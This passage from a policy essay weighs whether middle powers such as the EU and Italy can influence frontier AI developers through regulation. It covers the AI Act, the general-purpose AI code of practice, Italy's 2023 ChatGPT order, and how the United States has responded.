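Schwab and colleagues present Leicht as the main critic of middle-power regulation. In their account, Leicht argues that delays and political pressure have weakened the EU's AI Act, that no international agreement can bind an American government determined to control its own AI industry, and that Washington now notices technology rules it once overlooked. Leicht therefore thinks middle powers should govern how people deploy AI at home. Schwab and colleagues reply that most already do, since their rules mainly cover public bodies,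 platforms, banks and other users. This answers the charge that middle powers are wasting their effort on frontier developers, but it also confirms that they put little legal pressure on those developers.

The EU might still influence models elsewhere, just as its privacy law led companies to change their systems worldwide. Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement about this. One side argues that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and only write extra documents for Europe. The other points out that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for safety measures in the model itself, which would be expensive to vary by country. The second argument is stronger for frontier models, but the code binds only companies that sign it.

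### Has pressure changed anyone's course?

Developers have made specific concessions to European regulators. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there. It restored the service about four weeks later, after adding clearer privacy information, an age check and a way for Europeans to object to the use of their data in training. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also signed the EU's code of practice in 2025, though Meta refused. Italy's case shows that one middle power can make a leading developer change its product, but not that it could make one delay or abandon a more capable model, which would cost the developer far more.

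Producer states have conceded less on AI. The clearest American retreat was over Greenland, but that dispute concerned territory. Washington restored Fable 5 in July 2026 and dropped its objection to early British testing in October, though no public evidence shows that allied pressure caused either decision. Neither the United States nor China has accepted international control in response to the Norwegian-Finnish call. The United Arab Emirates won much easier access to American chips by offering money, energy and political alignment, not by threatening to withhold them.
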